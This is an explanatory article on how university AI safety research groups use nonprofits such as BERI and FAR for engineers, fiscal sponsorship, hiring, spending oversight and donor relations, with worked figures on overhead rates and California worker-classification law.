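The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) started in 2022 to provide academics with engineers. Its leaders were Ethan Perez, who had recently finished a PhD at New York University, and three doctoral students: Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons at Berkeley and Claudia Shi at Columbia. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but lacked an institution or hiring process. Many talented people also wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a first job in it. FAR would hire these people to work on researchers' projects.

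FAR described BERI as providing "operations as a service" and itself as providing "a technical team as a service." BERI mostly hired people when a partner asked for them, while FAR recruited, trained and managed its own team. FAR warned that if too many researchers wanted help, it would choose those whose research it considered most promising.

FAR offered to pay engineers $50 to $100 an hour on contracts of 6 to 12 months, for at least 20 hours a week. An engineer working 20 hours a week for six months would have cost $26,000 to $52,000. FAR also sought communication specialists, at $30 to $80 an hour, for technical writing, graphic design and similar work. Researchers paid nothing at first because FAR used its general funding, but it planned to charge heavy users at cost. The offer suited professors who needed an experienced programmer and had no time to train one.

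FAR avoided setting up its own charity at the start by using a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, to which it sent its bills for payment. FAR explained in *Operations Manager*, an early job advertisement, that the arrangement didn't allow it to hire employees directly, so new hires would work as contractors and might become employees once FAR was independent. A group that wants to hire people as employees should ask a sponsor whether it can do so before signing.

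FAR's four core partners, its main clients, were its own leaders: Gleave, Emmons, Perez and Shi. It was also working on a trial basis with the laboratories of two professors, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge, and with a few individual researchers. FAR then had the equivalent of six full-time staff. It planned to add partners within three to six months and thought it could grow at least tenfold.

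FAR, now called FAR.AI, grew mainly as a research organization. During 2025 it secured more than $30 million in commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists plans to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance division, train at least 20 fellows annually and hold more workshops, but none to lend engineers to professors.

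A professor can still benefit from FAR.AI by reading its papers, attending its workshops, sending it a student or proposing a joint project. These activities may well do more for AI safety than lending out a few engineers would have. But a professor who wants an engineer to work on their own question now has to go to BERI, find a fiscal sponsor or persuade the university to hire one.

The change is not very surprising, since FAR already had most of what a research organization needs. It recruited and managed its own engineers, had views about which research mattered and was run by researchers with projects of their own. Funders were also willing to pay for a research organization. Any nonprofit that manages researchers for academics could make the same change. A laboratory that uses one should keep its code where its own members can reach it, have the engineer document the work and ask for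 enough notice to finish a paper if the nonprofit withdraws.

### The group's own nonprofit

A group that sets up its own charity can avoid depending on someone else's priorities, but it also has to run the charity. BERI (2017) reported in mid-2017, several months after incorporating, that most of its effort had gone into creating the organization and discussing possible projects.

A charity still needs administrative work after it opens. BERI's *Transparency* includes its bylaws, a conflict-of-interest policy, a code of conduct, annual tax returns, audited accounts and a way to report misconduct to an outside mediator. A board has to oversee all this. If the professor sits on the board, the university will want to know, and the professor should not be the only person who can approve payments to the laboratory.

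BERI's first budget gives a rough idea of when this is worth the expense. Its core operations would have cost about $108,000 a year. A sponsor charging 10 percent would collect that much only from a project receiving about $1.1 million a year. Some of BERI's core staff would have spent time helping researchers, so a charity that did only its own paperwork could be cheaper. Even so, a single laboratory with a few hundred thousand dollars a year would do better with a sponsor. It can leave later, as did FAR and MATS, the training program BERI used to house.

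### What a group gets from $100,000

Suppose a donor has $100,000 for a laboratory. The university charges indirect costs at a rate *r* on the laboratory's direct costs, meaning what it spends on the research itself. Direct costs *D* plus the charge *rD* must add up to $100,000, so the laboratory gets

*D* = $100,000 / (1 + *r*).

If a university charges overhead at 10 percent of direct costs, a $100,000 grant leaves the group $90,909. At a 60 percent rate, the group gets $62,500, so the university takes 37.5 percent of the grant. A sponsor that takes 10 percent of receipts leaves $90,000, which is far more than the group would get from the university at the 60 percent rate and slightly less than at the 10 percent rate.

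More generally, a sponsor that takes a share *s* of receipts costs the same as a university that charges a rate *r* when *r* = *s* / (1 − *s*). A sponsor that charges 10 percent saves money only if the university's rate is above 11.1 percent, and one that charges 15 percent saves money only if the university's rate is above 17.6 percent.

The University of California's full rates are well above that. *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) gives an average of 59.3 percent for on-campus research. Each campus negotiates its own rate with the federal government, so a Berkeley group should use Berkeley's current rate rather than the average. University policy applies these rates to private sponsors as well as federal agencies, with exceptions. UCLA charges 57.5 percent for on-campus research but 26 percent for off-campus work. The rate for California state agency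 projects is 40 percent from July 2026, according to UC Irvine's *State of California Indirect Cost Rate*.

Private donors can often get the most useful exception, a lower rate. According to the campus guide *Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Cost Rates*, UC campuses consider lower rates for nonprofit sponsors and can approve one for all of a sponsor's grants based on that sponsor's own policy. Many private foundations have such a policy, and caps of 10 or 15 percent are common. The table assumes that the charge applies to every direct cost.

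| Route for $100,000 | Charge | Left for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| UC, average full rate | 59.3% of direct costs | $62,775 |
| UC, California state agency | 40% of direct costs | $71,429 |
| UCLA, off campus | 26% of direct costs | $79,365 |
| Sponsor, top of the usual Model A range | 15% of receipts | $85,000 |
| University, funder's cap of 15% | 15% of direct costs | $86,957 |
| Sponsor, bottom of the usual Model A range | 10% of receipts | $90,000 |
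| University, funder's cap of 10% | 10% of direct costs | $90,909 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $93,500 |

A sponsor that charges 10 percent therefore saves the laboratory about $27,000 compared with UC's average full rate, but it saves nothing if the donor caps indirect costs at 10 percent. The donor's policy can matter more than the choice of sponsor, so the lab manager should check it first. Some donors also limit sponsors' fees.

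If the university accepts the money as a gift, it normally charges no indirect costs, though it may take a fee. The laboratory can compare this fee with the sponsor's if both are taken out of the money received. With a 5 percent fee, for example, the laboratory would keep $95,000 of $100,000, more than under any route in the table. Berkeley's fundraising office can tell the laboratory the current fee and whether it applies to the fund in question.

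Buying equipment can also remove the saving from using a sponsor. Universities usually charge indirect costs on "modified" direct costs, which exclude items such as expensive equipment and student tuition, while a sponsor's fee normally applies to all the money. If a laboratory spends $80,000 of a $100,000 grant on a computing server that qualifies as equipment, a university charging 59.3 percent takes only about $7,400, while the sponsor takes $10,000. At these rates, the university becomes cheaper once equipment takes up more than about $73,000 of the grant.

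The laboratory gets the least when both the sponsor and the university take a share. If a sponsor takes 10 percent of $100,000 and passes the remaining $90,000 to the university as a grant at the full average rate, the laboratory gets only about $56,500. This could happen if a group raises money through a sponsor and then decides to spend it on a graduate student. Only the university can employ graduate students as students, so money for them should generally go straight to the university.

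The comparison also leaves out what the university's charge pays for. An assistant who works in the laboratory uses its rooms, electricity and network whether or not the university gets anything from the grant, which is one reason universities object to losing the money. An assistant who works remotely uses much less of these, so UCLA's 26 percent rate may be a fairer comparison than its 57.5 percent rate, if the campus agrees that the project counts as off campus.

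BERI is hard to place in the table because it offered its services to university groups for free in 2022 and 2023, but its 2026 advertisement gives no fee for fiscal sponsorship. A group should ask for a written quote. Open Philanthropy has made grants for BERI's general support, including one of $100,000, partly so that researchers don't have to pay for BERI's staff.

The cost to a funder includes the support organization's core operations. In BERI's 2017 request, core operations came to about 67 percent of the amount for CHAI's contractors, which is higher than UC's average overhead rate. BERI's core staff would also have taken over work from CHAI's researchers, but a funder who paid for all the core operations would not have saved money on overhead.

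## Employing people who work inside a university group

When a support organization pays someone who works under a professor, that person answers to both. The organization, the professor and the university should agree on who is responsible for what before the person starts.

### Defining the job

The professor should first write down the tasks, the hours, the length of the job and who will assign the work. For the Princeton job, BERI wanted an administrator who had some background in robotics or AI, could support research operations, publications and outreach, and was comfortable working independently. Independence matters in a 10-hour-a-week job because a professor who spends two hours a week explaining tasks loses much of the benefit.

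If the assistant is an employee, the charity pays its share of Social Security and Medicare taxes on top of the $9,100 to $13,000 in wages for the first six months. Its share is 7.65 percent of wages, or about $700 to $1,000. Workers' compensation insurance adds a little more.

A professor may also want to ask whether the university could offer the same job. Princeton University's job posting *Independent Contractor (IC)* advertises for a part-time research software engineer to maintain a public leaderboard of AI agents. The group that runs the leaderboard was looking for a contractor itself, apparently without a charity's help.

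### Employee or contractor

An independent contractor runs a business and pays their own taxes, while an employee works under someone else's direction and has legal protections such as a minimum wage. Hiring a contractor is less work for a charity, but the charity can't simply choose. California has one of the stricter rules, a law called AB 5 that took effect in January 2020. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring body proves three things, which California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* sets out as the "ABC test":

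- **A:** The worker is free from the hiring body's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the hiring body's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business that does the same kind of work.

Suppose BERI hires a machine learning engineer in Berkeley as a contractor, and a professor at CHAI gives the engineer tasks every morning. BERI would have a weak defense under condition A if it argued that the professor controls the work and BERI does not, because BERI hired the engineer to work under the professor's direction. A hiring body can also have enough control without managing the details. The argument might lead a court to treat the university as an employer too, which the university would not welcome.

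Condition B is probably the hardest for BERI to meet. A shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak meets it because the shop doesn't sell plumbing, but a bakery that regularly hires cake decorators does not. BERI exists to supply staff and services to research groups, so an engineer it hires for CHAI is much more like the cake decorator.

A freelance engineer with a registered business, a website and several clients might meet condition C, but a recent graduate whose only client is BERI would not, even if they plan to find other clients later.

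BERI would have to prove all three conditions, so this engineer is almost certainly an employee. Calling the engineer a contractor in a contract or paying them without deducting tax doesn't change that.

AB 5 has exceptions, and UC San Diego tells its departments to work out which test applies before they assess a worker. For some occupations, California uses the older Borello test, named after a 1989 court case. It weighs many factors, including who controls the work, who supplies the tools and workplace, how long the job lasts and whether pay is by the hour or by the job. Illustrators, graphic designers, copy editors and grant writers can come under Borello if their contracts meet further requirements. The illustrator in BERI's 2017 budget could therefore qualify as a contractor more easily than the machine learning engineer. Some licensed engineers are also exempt from the ABC test, but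 few machine learning engineers hold a state engineering license.

Another exception covers contracts between businesses. The contractor must be free of the hiring business's control, negotiate their own rates, use their own tools and be able to take other clients. They must also serve the hiring business directly rather than its customers, which is a problem for BERI if a court regards CHAI as its customer. That last requirement doesn't apply to a firm that regularly works for other businesses and sends its own employees to do the job under its own name. BERI would therefore be safer hiring a web design company than a freelancer to work on CHAI's site. An engineer who spends months in a professor's laboratory, paid by the hour and using university computers, would probably also be an employee under Borello.

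In 2017, BERI planned to hire a machine learning engineer as a contractor. The California Supreme Court adopted the ABC test for classifying workers the following year, so a charity that copied the plan in California today would take a serious legal risk. BERI now lists AB 5 among the rules its next deputy director should know or learn.

If an employer knowingly misclassifies an employee as a contractor, California can impose a penalty of $5,000 to $25,000 per violation, in addition to claims for unpaid wages and taxes. A single penalty could be larger than the total wages for the Princeton job. Workers treated as contractors also don't get overtime, unemployment insurance or the state's help in recovering unpaid wages.

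Other states and the federal government use different tests, so a person can be an employee under California law but not under federal law. The charity should therefore find out where a remote worker will live before it drafts the contract. BERI's Princeton job was fully remote, so the relevant state law might not be New Jersey's.

### Workers abroad and visas

A US charity that wants to employ someone in, say, Germany would normally have to register there, run a German payroll and follow German rules on dismissal. It can avoid this by using an employer-of-record firm, which signs the employment contract, pays the wages and local taxes, and bills the charity. The group's professor still directs the work.

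These firms usually charge a monthly fee for each worker, which makes them expensive for small jobs. The Princeton assistant would earn about $1,500 to $2,200 a month, so a $500 monthly fee would add between a quarter and a third to the cost. For a job that small, the charity would do better to find a genuine freelancer, if local law allows it, or to recruit in a country where it can already employ people.

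If the worker needs a visa to work in the United States, the university is often the better employer. The H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, requires an employer's sponsorship. Congress limits the number of new H-1B visas each year, so most companies have to enter a lottery, but universities are exempt from the limit and can apply at any time. They also have offices that routinely handle these applications.

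The exemption also covers nonprofit research organizations and nonprofits with close ties to a university. METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, told applicants for an engineering job that it could probably sponsor an exempt H-1B. BERI may find it harder to qualify because it mainly provides administration and is legally separate from its partners. It did not offer sponsorship for its deputy director in 2026.

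Visas also restrict side jobs. A postdoctoral researcher on a university's H-1B can't do paid work for a charity unless the charity files its own petition, and international students face limits on off-campus work. A professor should check these restrictions before offering a lab member extra hours.

### Recruitment and the trial

BERI's staff run hiring rounds for the groups they support. The professor still has to judge whether an applicant can do the work, so the charity usually advertises the job, collects applications and checks references, while the professor sets a test task and interviews the finalists.

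The two-month trial that BERI typically used in 2017 is about 350 hours of full-time work, which is enough to see whether an engineer can finish something. At 10 hours a week, two months is only about 87 hours, and a third of the Princeton assistant's six-month first term. A professor hiring for so few hours might learn more from a paid test task of a day or two, followed by a fixed term like Princeton's.

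The test for whether a worker is a contractor also applies during a trial. In California, the charity can hire the person as an employee for the trial and keep most of its flexibility, since either side can normally end a job there at any time. The charity should tell the worker what it will judge, when it will decide and whether anyone else is trying out for the same job.

### Who owns the code

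Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns the code that employees write as part of their job, but contractors generally own the code they write unless they sign the rights away. If a professor pays a contractor through a charity for a year of software development, the contractor could therefore still own the code after leaving.

The university may also have a claim to an engineer's inventions. The University of California's patent policy requires people who use its research facilities to agree to assign their inventions to it, even if someone else employs them. If BERI's contract also assigned an engineer's inventions to BERI, the engineer would have promised the same inventions to two owners. The charity can avoid this by writing into its contract that the university's claim comes first, or by asking the university to waive its claim in writing. If an employer-of-record firm is involved,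 it also has to pass on any rights it acquires.

Most AI safety groups want other researchers to use their software, so they can often agree to release it under an open-source license. Anyone can then keep using the code, so it matters much less who owns the copyright. But only the owner can grant the license, so the parties have to settle ownership first.

### Access to buildings, computers and data

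The charity can put someone on its payroll, but only the university can give them a door card or a network account. Universities commonly do this by making the person a visitor or affiliate with a faculty sponsor. The professor should request this status as soon as a candidate accepts, because otherwise the charity may pay an engineer for weeks before they can log in. A remote assistant may need only an email account and a shared folder.

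People whom a nonprofit employs but who have access to a university may also have to follow the university's rules. Stanford University's *1.1.1 University Code of Conduct* applies to contractors and others who perform services for the university, and to volunteers. An engineer whom BERI placed in a Stanford laboratory would probably have to follow both Stanford's code and BERI's own, which covers all BERI employees and contractors.

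Confidential data needs separate permission. A company that lends a laboratory an unreleased model may allow only university employees to use it, and an ethics committee may have approved only named people to see study volunteers' answers. A charity's employee is an outsider under agreements like these, even if they sit beside the students every day, so the professor should get them added before sharing any files.

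Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to help CHAI set up its own computing cluster, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. This kind of role needs the most care because a system administrator can usually read every user's files. The university should therefore have a confidentiality agreement directly with the administrator and be able to shut off their access without waiting for the charity.

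### Supervision, authorship and complaints

The professor should assign and review the research, while the charity should control pay, hours, leave and dismissal. These roles can conflict. For example, most hourly employees in California earn overtime after eight hours in a day, so when a professor asks an hourly engineer to stay late before a conference deadline, the charity pays the overtime. The charity could set a monthly limit on overtime and let the professor decide when to use it.

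BERI's few core staff can't watch what happens in every laboratory. A short monthly call with the worker, partly without the professor, would give BERI a chance to find out if the job has changed or the worker has nothing to do.

Authorship should depend on what someone contributed to a paper, not on who paid them. Engineers are easy to leave out because people may regard their code as a service, and because a contractor who has left can't easily object. The professor should tell a new engineer what kind of contribution would make them an author, and discuss it again when the group starts writing. The paper should name the engineer's actual employer.

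Harassment is harder to deal with because neither BERI nor the university controls the whole situation. A worker can report it to BERI's executive director or, anonymously, to a professional mediator whom BERI does not employ. BERI wrote its policy for complaints about its own employees, contractors, board members and other representatives. If a BERI assistant accuses a professor, BERI can move the assistant or end the collaboration, but only the university can discipline the professor. The assistant should therefore get the contact details for both organizations' complaint procedures on the first day.

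An assistant may also keep quiet because the professor will decide whether to extend the job. The charity can reduce this fear by promising to pay the assistant for the rest of the term if a good-faith complaint makes it impossible for the assistant to stay in the laboratory. For the Princeton job, that would cost at most $13,000 plus payroll taxes.

### Ending or extending the job

BERI advertised a full-time engineering job at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with funding for at least one year. Like the Princeton job, it could continue after its initial funding only if BERI raised more money, which it needed to do during that year. Workers on such terms may not know until late whether they still have a job, and good engineers will start looking elsewhere. A charity should set a date, perhaps two months before the contract ends, by which it will either extend the job or tell the worker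 to look for another.

When someone leaves, the professor needs the code, the passwords and a written explanation of unfinished work. The university has to close the person's accounts, but it may not hear about the departure unless the charity or professor reports it. In California, an employer that dismisses someone must immediately pay all the wages it owes them, so the professor should talk to the charity before sending anyone home.

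### The engineers at CHAI

The largest early test of this arrangement was at CHAI. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 for machine learning engineers there. At the $50 to $100 an hour that the Fund for Alignment Research later offered its engineers, this would have paid for 1.2 to 2.4 years of full-time work. In November, Open Philanthropy added $705,000 over two years for one year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI and two years of other support for CHAI, but it did not publish how the money was split.

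It is hard to find out what the engineers did. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the two grants do not name the engineers or list what they were to build. CHAI later published software of the kind BERI had proposed in 2017. In July 2019, it announced that Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer had written a library of imitation learning algorithms, which train an AI system to copy demonstrations of a task (CHAI, 2019). Gleave was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the announcement does not mention BERI.

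Wang and Toyer also worked on *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested whether a system needs fewer demonstrations if it also learns to pick out useful features in images. They compared five such methods on ten tasks in three training setups, with at least five repetitions each, for a total of about 950 training runs including baselines. The methods improved little on randomly altering the training images, for example by shifting or rotating them. The team also released well-documented, reusable code.

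BERI thought CHAI needed engineers for this sort of work. It took a lot of programming, and a mostly negative result may help a young researcher's career less than a new method would. But the paper lists eight of its twelve authors under UC Berkeley and none under BERI. It acknowledges an unspecified grant from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded CHAI through the university. BERI's engineers may have contributed to the library, the paper, both or neither.

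Open Philanthropy kept funding BERI's work with CHAI, which suggests that it was satisfied with the results. But BERI had planned to show funders, in confidence, its records of contractors' hours and researchers' satisfaction, so outsiders can't easily check how well the work went. A group could avoid this uncertainty by stating in its annual report how many months each engineer worked and which software and papers they contributed to, with the engineer's permission.

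The job at Amherst is easier to follow because it had one defined product. Sawyer Bernath advertised for an engineer to build a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms, a type of machine learning that lets users set safety constraints. The Long-Term Future Fund funded the job with a grant for that project alone. Sony AI's profile *Austin Hoag* describes a physicist who developed open-source safety and fairness software as a machine learning engineer at BERI, then joined Sony's AI ethics team. The profile doesn't name the laboratory, but the description fits the Amherst job well.

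### What the workers gain and give up

BERI pays $35 to $50 an hour, which can match a university's pay. A robotics and architecture laboratory at Princeton University advertised a full-time post helping to run the laboratory and its research at $70,000 to $80,000 a year, or about $34 to $38 an hour. BERI's rate looks generous by comparison, because the Princeton post was for an experienced scholar.

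The university post was not much more secure, since it lasted one year and renewal depended on performance and funding. The jobs differ more in what they provide besides salary. Research fellows in Princeton University's AI laboratory are offered benefits, office space, equipment, computing and annual research support. BERI employees may get some of these through the professor, but they don't have the right to them that a member of the university would. They also lack a university title, which can matter when they apply for grants or academic jobs.

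A university would seldom give full benefits for a job of 10 hours a week either, so the Princeton assistant probably gave up less than a full-time engineer would. The assistant could work from home, keep another job and find out whether they liked AI safety research. Such a job may suit a freelancer insured through a spouse, but an engineer who needs health insurance or a visa would usually do better to ask the professor for a university post first.

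## Spending discretionary money and answering to its donors

Besides hiring people, a support organization can pay for a group's software, computing, travel and workshop lunches. It has to be able to justify each payment to its auditor, the tax authorities and the donor whose money it used.

### From a professor's request to the audit

Suppose a laboratory can spend $10,000 a year through a support organization, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT could if BERI spread its $30,000 grant evenly over three years. The laboratory's professor asks for $2,400 of cloud computing to finish an experiment.

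Someone at the charity first checks that the experiment fits the charity's mission and the purpose the donor set. Then they work out what the laboratory has left:

available money = money received − money spent − money promised

If the laboratory has spent $5,200 and promised an assistant another $2,600 in wages, the account still holds $4,800, but only $2,200 is available. The request exceeds that by $200. The professor can buy less computing or ask the charity to cover the difference from its general funds.

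The person who approves a payment should not be the one who asked for it. Ideally, a third person would compare the payment with the bank statement, but this is difficult in an office of two or three people. BERI's tax returns for 2023 and 2024 list its executive director at the time as the person who kept its books. BERI therefore depends more on outside checks. It spent $32,320 on accounting in 2024, according to a copy of that year's return on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. Each board member also has to approve the return individually before BERI files it.

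The charity should pay the computing company directly if it can, so that the invoice is in the charity's name and the professor never handles the money. If the professor has already paid, the charity needs a receipt. The *FAQ for Expense Reimbursements* (2026) from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a nonprofit that funds biomedical research, requires travelers to provide receipts to satisfy "audit and tax law requirements." Boston College advises its researchers not to pay the costs of other travelers, including graduate students, and prefers to reimburse each person directly.

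At the end of the year, an auditor picks a sample of payments and compares the request, approval, invoice and bank record for each. BERI publishes audited accounts for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023, but accountants reviewed its 2019 accounts without auditing them, according to its transparency page. In a review, accountants mostly question staff and compare figures, so they are less likely to find a false receipt than in an audit. California requires an audit from charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue, and BERI had only $0.86 million in 2019.

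Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, gives BERI full marks for having an audit committee and for reporting no major diversion of its assets. These marks are based on BERI's own answers on its 2024 tax return, so they are weaker evidence than the audits.

### What "discretionary" allows

Discretionary money still belongs to the charity, which must be able to refuse a professor's request. If it had to hand over whatever the professor asked for, it would be little more than a channel for gifts to the professor, and donors could lose their tax deductions. BERI can agree to nearly every request as long as it makes each decision itself.

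Donor restrictions also limit BERI's discretion over its money. At the end of 2024, they applied to $3.42 million of its $4.31 million in net assets, or 79 percent. The remaining $891,498 would have covered about six weeks of spending at that year's rate, so BERI may not be able to pay easily for a professor's new project.

Charity law also forbids spending that mainly serves someone's private interests. Some personal benefit is unavoidable, such as a free lunch at a workshop, but the lunch has to serve the workshop's purpose. Under Boston College's rules on research grants, for example, a conference grant can pay for meals if the conference has a formal agenda with talks throughout the day, the approved budget includes the meals and the organizer supplies a list of participants. It can't pay for a dinner with collaborators to discuss research, or for a party to thank the laboratory.

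A private charity may be more generous than this if its donors agree. BERI lists food among its common purchases, and it could reasonably buy lunch for collaborators who spend a day planning an experiment. A dinner for the professor's family would be a misuse of the money even if someone mentioned the experiment. Other purchases can be allowable or doubtful depending on the details:

| Purchase | Usually allowable | Doubtful |
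|---|---|---|
| Meal | Lunch at a workshop with an agenda and a list of participants | Dinner for friends who happen to be researchers |
| Travel | A flight to present a paper | Extra hotel nights for a holiday |
| Laptop | The charity owns it and gets it back | The professor keeps it when the project ends |
| Computing | Experiments within the donor's purpose | Work for the professor's company |

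Equipment needs its own records because it lasts longer than the grant that paid for it. At the end of 2024, BERI's books included equipment that had cost $708,508 and was worth $385,903 after depreciation. Some of this is probably the computing cluster it bought for CHAI. The laboratory and the charity should agree at the time of purchase on who will insure the equipment, who can use it and where it will go if the collaboration ends.

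### What grants through BERI have paid for

After February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, to provide interns with research stipends, software and computing. If each intern cost $15,000 for a summer, $250,000 a year would pay for 16 interns. It makes sense to fund stipends and computing from one grant, because an intern without computing might be unable to run their experiments.

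Grants to other laboratories were much smaller. By 2025, Open Philanthropy had given BERI $59,400 for roboticist Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley, which studies how AI systems and robots can work with people. That would pay for about seven months of full-time help at $50 an hour. The $30,000 for Hadfield-Menell's group and the $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative were smaller still.

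Some donors pay BERI and the university for parts of the same work. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $713,000 to BERI to develop risk management frameworks and analyze AI standards. It gave a separate grant for related work to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research center at UC Berkeley. A donor can in this way pay for policy analysts through BERI and for academic staff through the university. The two budgets should show which tasks each grant covers, so that nobody charges the same hours twice.

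Other grants cover several projects at once. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money, gave BERI $881,000 for its collaborations with the cybersecurity center and CHAI and for the London program of MATS, the training program BERI used to house, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. BERI has to divide the money and track each part separately, because a surplus in London can't necessarily pay for a shortage at CHAI.

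BERI's tax returns show how it spent all its money, including the part that went to MATS:

| Type of spending | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $2,106,538 | $1,513,517 |
| Grants to organizations and individuals | $847,312 | $2,541,655 |
| Travel | $1,573,815 | $1,195,984 |
| Contractors and similar services | $910,289 | $1,253,006 |
| Information technology | $191,196 | $287,196 |
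| Rent and other costs of premises | $434,406 | $264,532 |
| Conferences and meetings | $244,462 | $147,484 |
| Grant money returned | $389,745 | $16,509 |
| Everything else | $254,725 | $345,578 |
| Total | $6,952,488 | $7,565,461 |

The charity, which mainly supports AI research, spent more than four times as much on travel as on information technology in 2024. MATS, which brought its participants together in person, may account for some of the travel spending, but the table doesn't separate its travel from that of university groups.

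BERI's main university program cost $3.73 million in 2024, and its trial collaborations with a wider range of academics cost $196,602. MATS still accounted for $3.22 million. About half of that went to grants, mostly in a single transfer of $1,521,400 to the nonprofit MATS had set up for itself. This transfer explains much of the rise in grants between the two years.

BERI also sent $250,000 to Stanford. Stanford's rules then apply to the money, so a transfer like this is useful mainly for things that only the university can provide. BERI paid 62 people outside the United States a total of $66,000, a little over $1,000 each on average. At least some of this was prize money. The identity checks, paperwork and bank transfers can cost a lot relative to such small payments.

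Between 2017 and 2026, BERI spent more than $33 million on its programs and supported more than 550 researchers, staff, contractors and grantees. The newest awards are larger than earlier ones. Dustin Moskovitz's 2026 award for the Oxford China Policy Lab was about two and a half times the grant for CHAI's interns.

### Dependence on a few donors

Based on the totals on the EA Forum's page on BERI, about 70 percent of the money BERI had received by July 2022 came from Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The totals are probably reliable, because Sawyer Bernath, then BERI's head, entered them under the user name sawyer. The three sources are not fully independent, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes Tallinn's money.

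Later tax filings also show that BERI's funding was concentrated. Grantable, a database of grants, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024, of which $12.9 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation hosts donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money should go. The filings name the foundation but not the donors, so the $12.9 million could have come from one person or several. BERI publishes donors' names only with their permission and combines the other donations into a total for each year.

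BERI reported 88 percent "public support" for the same five years, far above the one-third that a charity of its kind normally needs. A charity can pass this test easily with only a handful of people behind the grants it receives, because a private donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support, while money from another public charity generally counts in full. Much of BERI's money came from public charities that host donor-advised funds.

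A few donors and BERI's very small core staff have a lot of influence over which academics get help. If one large donor loses interest, several laboratories could lose assistants in the same year. Professors may also choose projects they expect donors to like, even if nobody asks them to.

Staff can also have ties to particular groups. Elizabeth Cooper was a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from March 2024 to February 2025, while she was BERI's deputy director. According to the center's profile of her, she was also going to help its managers with fundraising. The experience may well have made BERI more useful to academics. But if the center and another group had asked for the same money, someone other than Cooper should have decided between them, and BERI had only one other full-time core employee.

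BERI would argue that the groups still set their own research. A professor decides what to study and publish, and BERI provides a programmer or pays for computing. In its 2024 tax return, BERI described its strategy as taking responsibility for projects that its research collaborators judge important for reducing existential risk. It expected these collaborators to have made that goal their "primary career ambition" and their main intellectual focus.

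BERI lets researchers judge what is important, which is a good answer to the worry that donors interfere in research. It doesn't address the worry about who gets help in the first place, because BERI gives this freedom only to researchers who already share its goal. A private charity is entitled to choose on that basis, as many foundations do. But if a department gets a large share of its research help this way, its students may move toward the topics with the most money.

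More donors would reduce the risk of a sudden loss. CHAI's work with BERI had several donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which recommended $481,000 for it in a grant published in July 2023. Tallinn also co-founded that institute, so a change in his views could affect more than one source. BERI's income from services also rose, from $279,826 in 2023 to $673,250 in 2024, about 12 percent of its 2024 revenue. That is still far too little to replace donations, and charging laboratories more would remove one of BERI's main attractions.

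A lab can protect itself by paying for its most important positions through the university and using donor money for work that could stop with a few months' notice. It can also ask BERI which donor pays for its assistant and when the grant ends.

### BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Andrew Critch founded both BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later became one of BERI's largest funders. A writer who reviewed AI safety charities described the fund's advisers as the people who made up BERI's board. Bernath replied that this was "not strictly true." The fund's website listed two advisers, Critch and Eric, whom Jess Riedel had replaced on BERI's board that year. The board by then consisted of Critch, Bernath and Riedel.

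Bernath had never taken part in the fund's operations or evaluated its grants, and wrote that doing so would be "a major conflict of interest" because BERI got so much money from the fund. Bernath said the mistake was easy to make given the two organizations' history, and the writer corrected the text.

The correction matters because a shared board could have awarded money to itself. But Critch still advised a fund that supported a charity whose board he led. In 2024 he was still BERI's unpaid board chair and president. BERI reported that two of its three voting board members that year were independent, and Critch was probably one of them. The tax form's definition of independence mostly concerns payments and business dealings with the charity, so it doesn't exclude someone who has influence over a donor.

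There is no evidence that this tie won BERI a grant it didn't deserve. The fund relies on several recommenders, and in its 2024 round, one of three panels recommended $85,000 for BERI's general support while the other two recommended nothing. Critch should still stay out of the fund's decisions about BERI, and BERI's other board members should approve its applications. Both organizations could easily publish a sentence each year confirming this.

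### Returning the money from FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after using its customers' deposits for other purposes. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given money to many researchers and nonprofits. BERI had received $100,000 from the fund by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on BERI.

The people running FTX's bankruptcy wanted the donations back to repay its creditors. A US court could order the return of payments made within 90 days of the bankruptcy filing, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). On February 5, 2023, FTX asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and warned that it might sue those who didn't. One recipient of more than $150,000 told Reuters that they were trying to give it back.

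BERI received its first $100,000 more than 90 days before the filing, but it could still have had to return the money. A US bankruptcy estate can also try to recover transfers made in the two years before a filing if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A donation can easily meet these conditions, even if the charity knew nothing about the fraud.

Some people in the effective altruism movement thought charities should return the FTX money whether or not a court could force them to, even if this meant canceling projects. Others pointed out that money sent back to FTX's foundation might never reach the customers who had lost their deposits. A settlement with the bankruptcy estate largely avoids that problem, because the estate exists to pay creditors. The settlement can also protect the charity from a later lawsuit.

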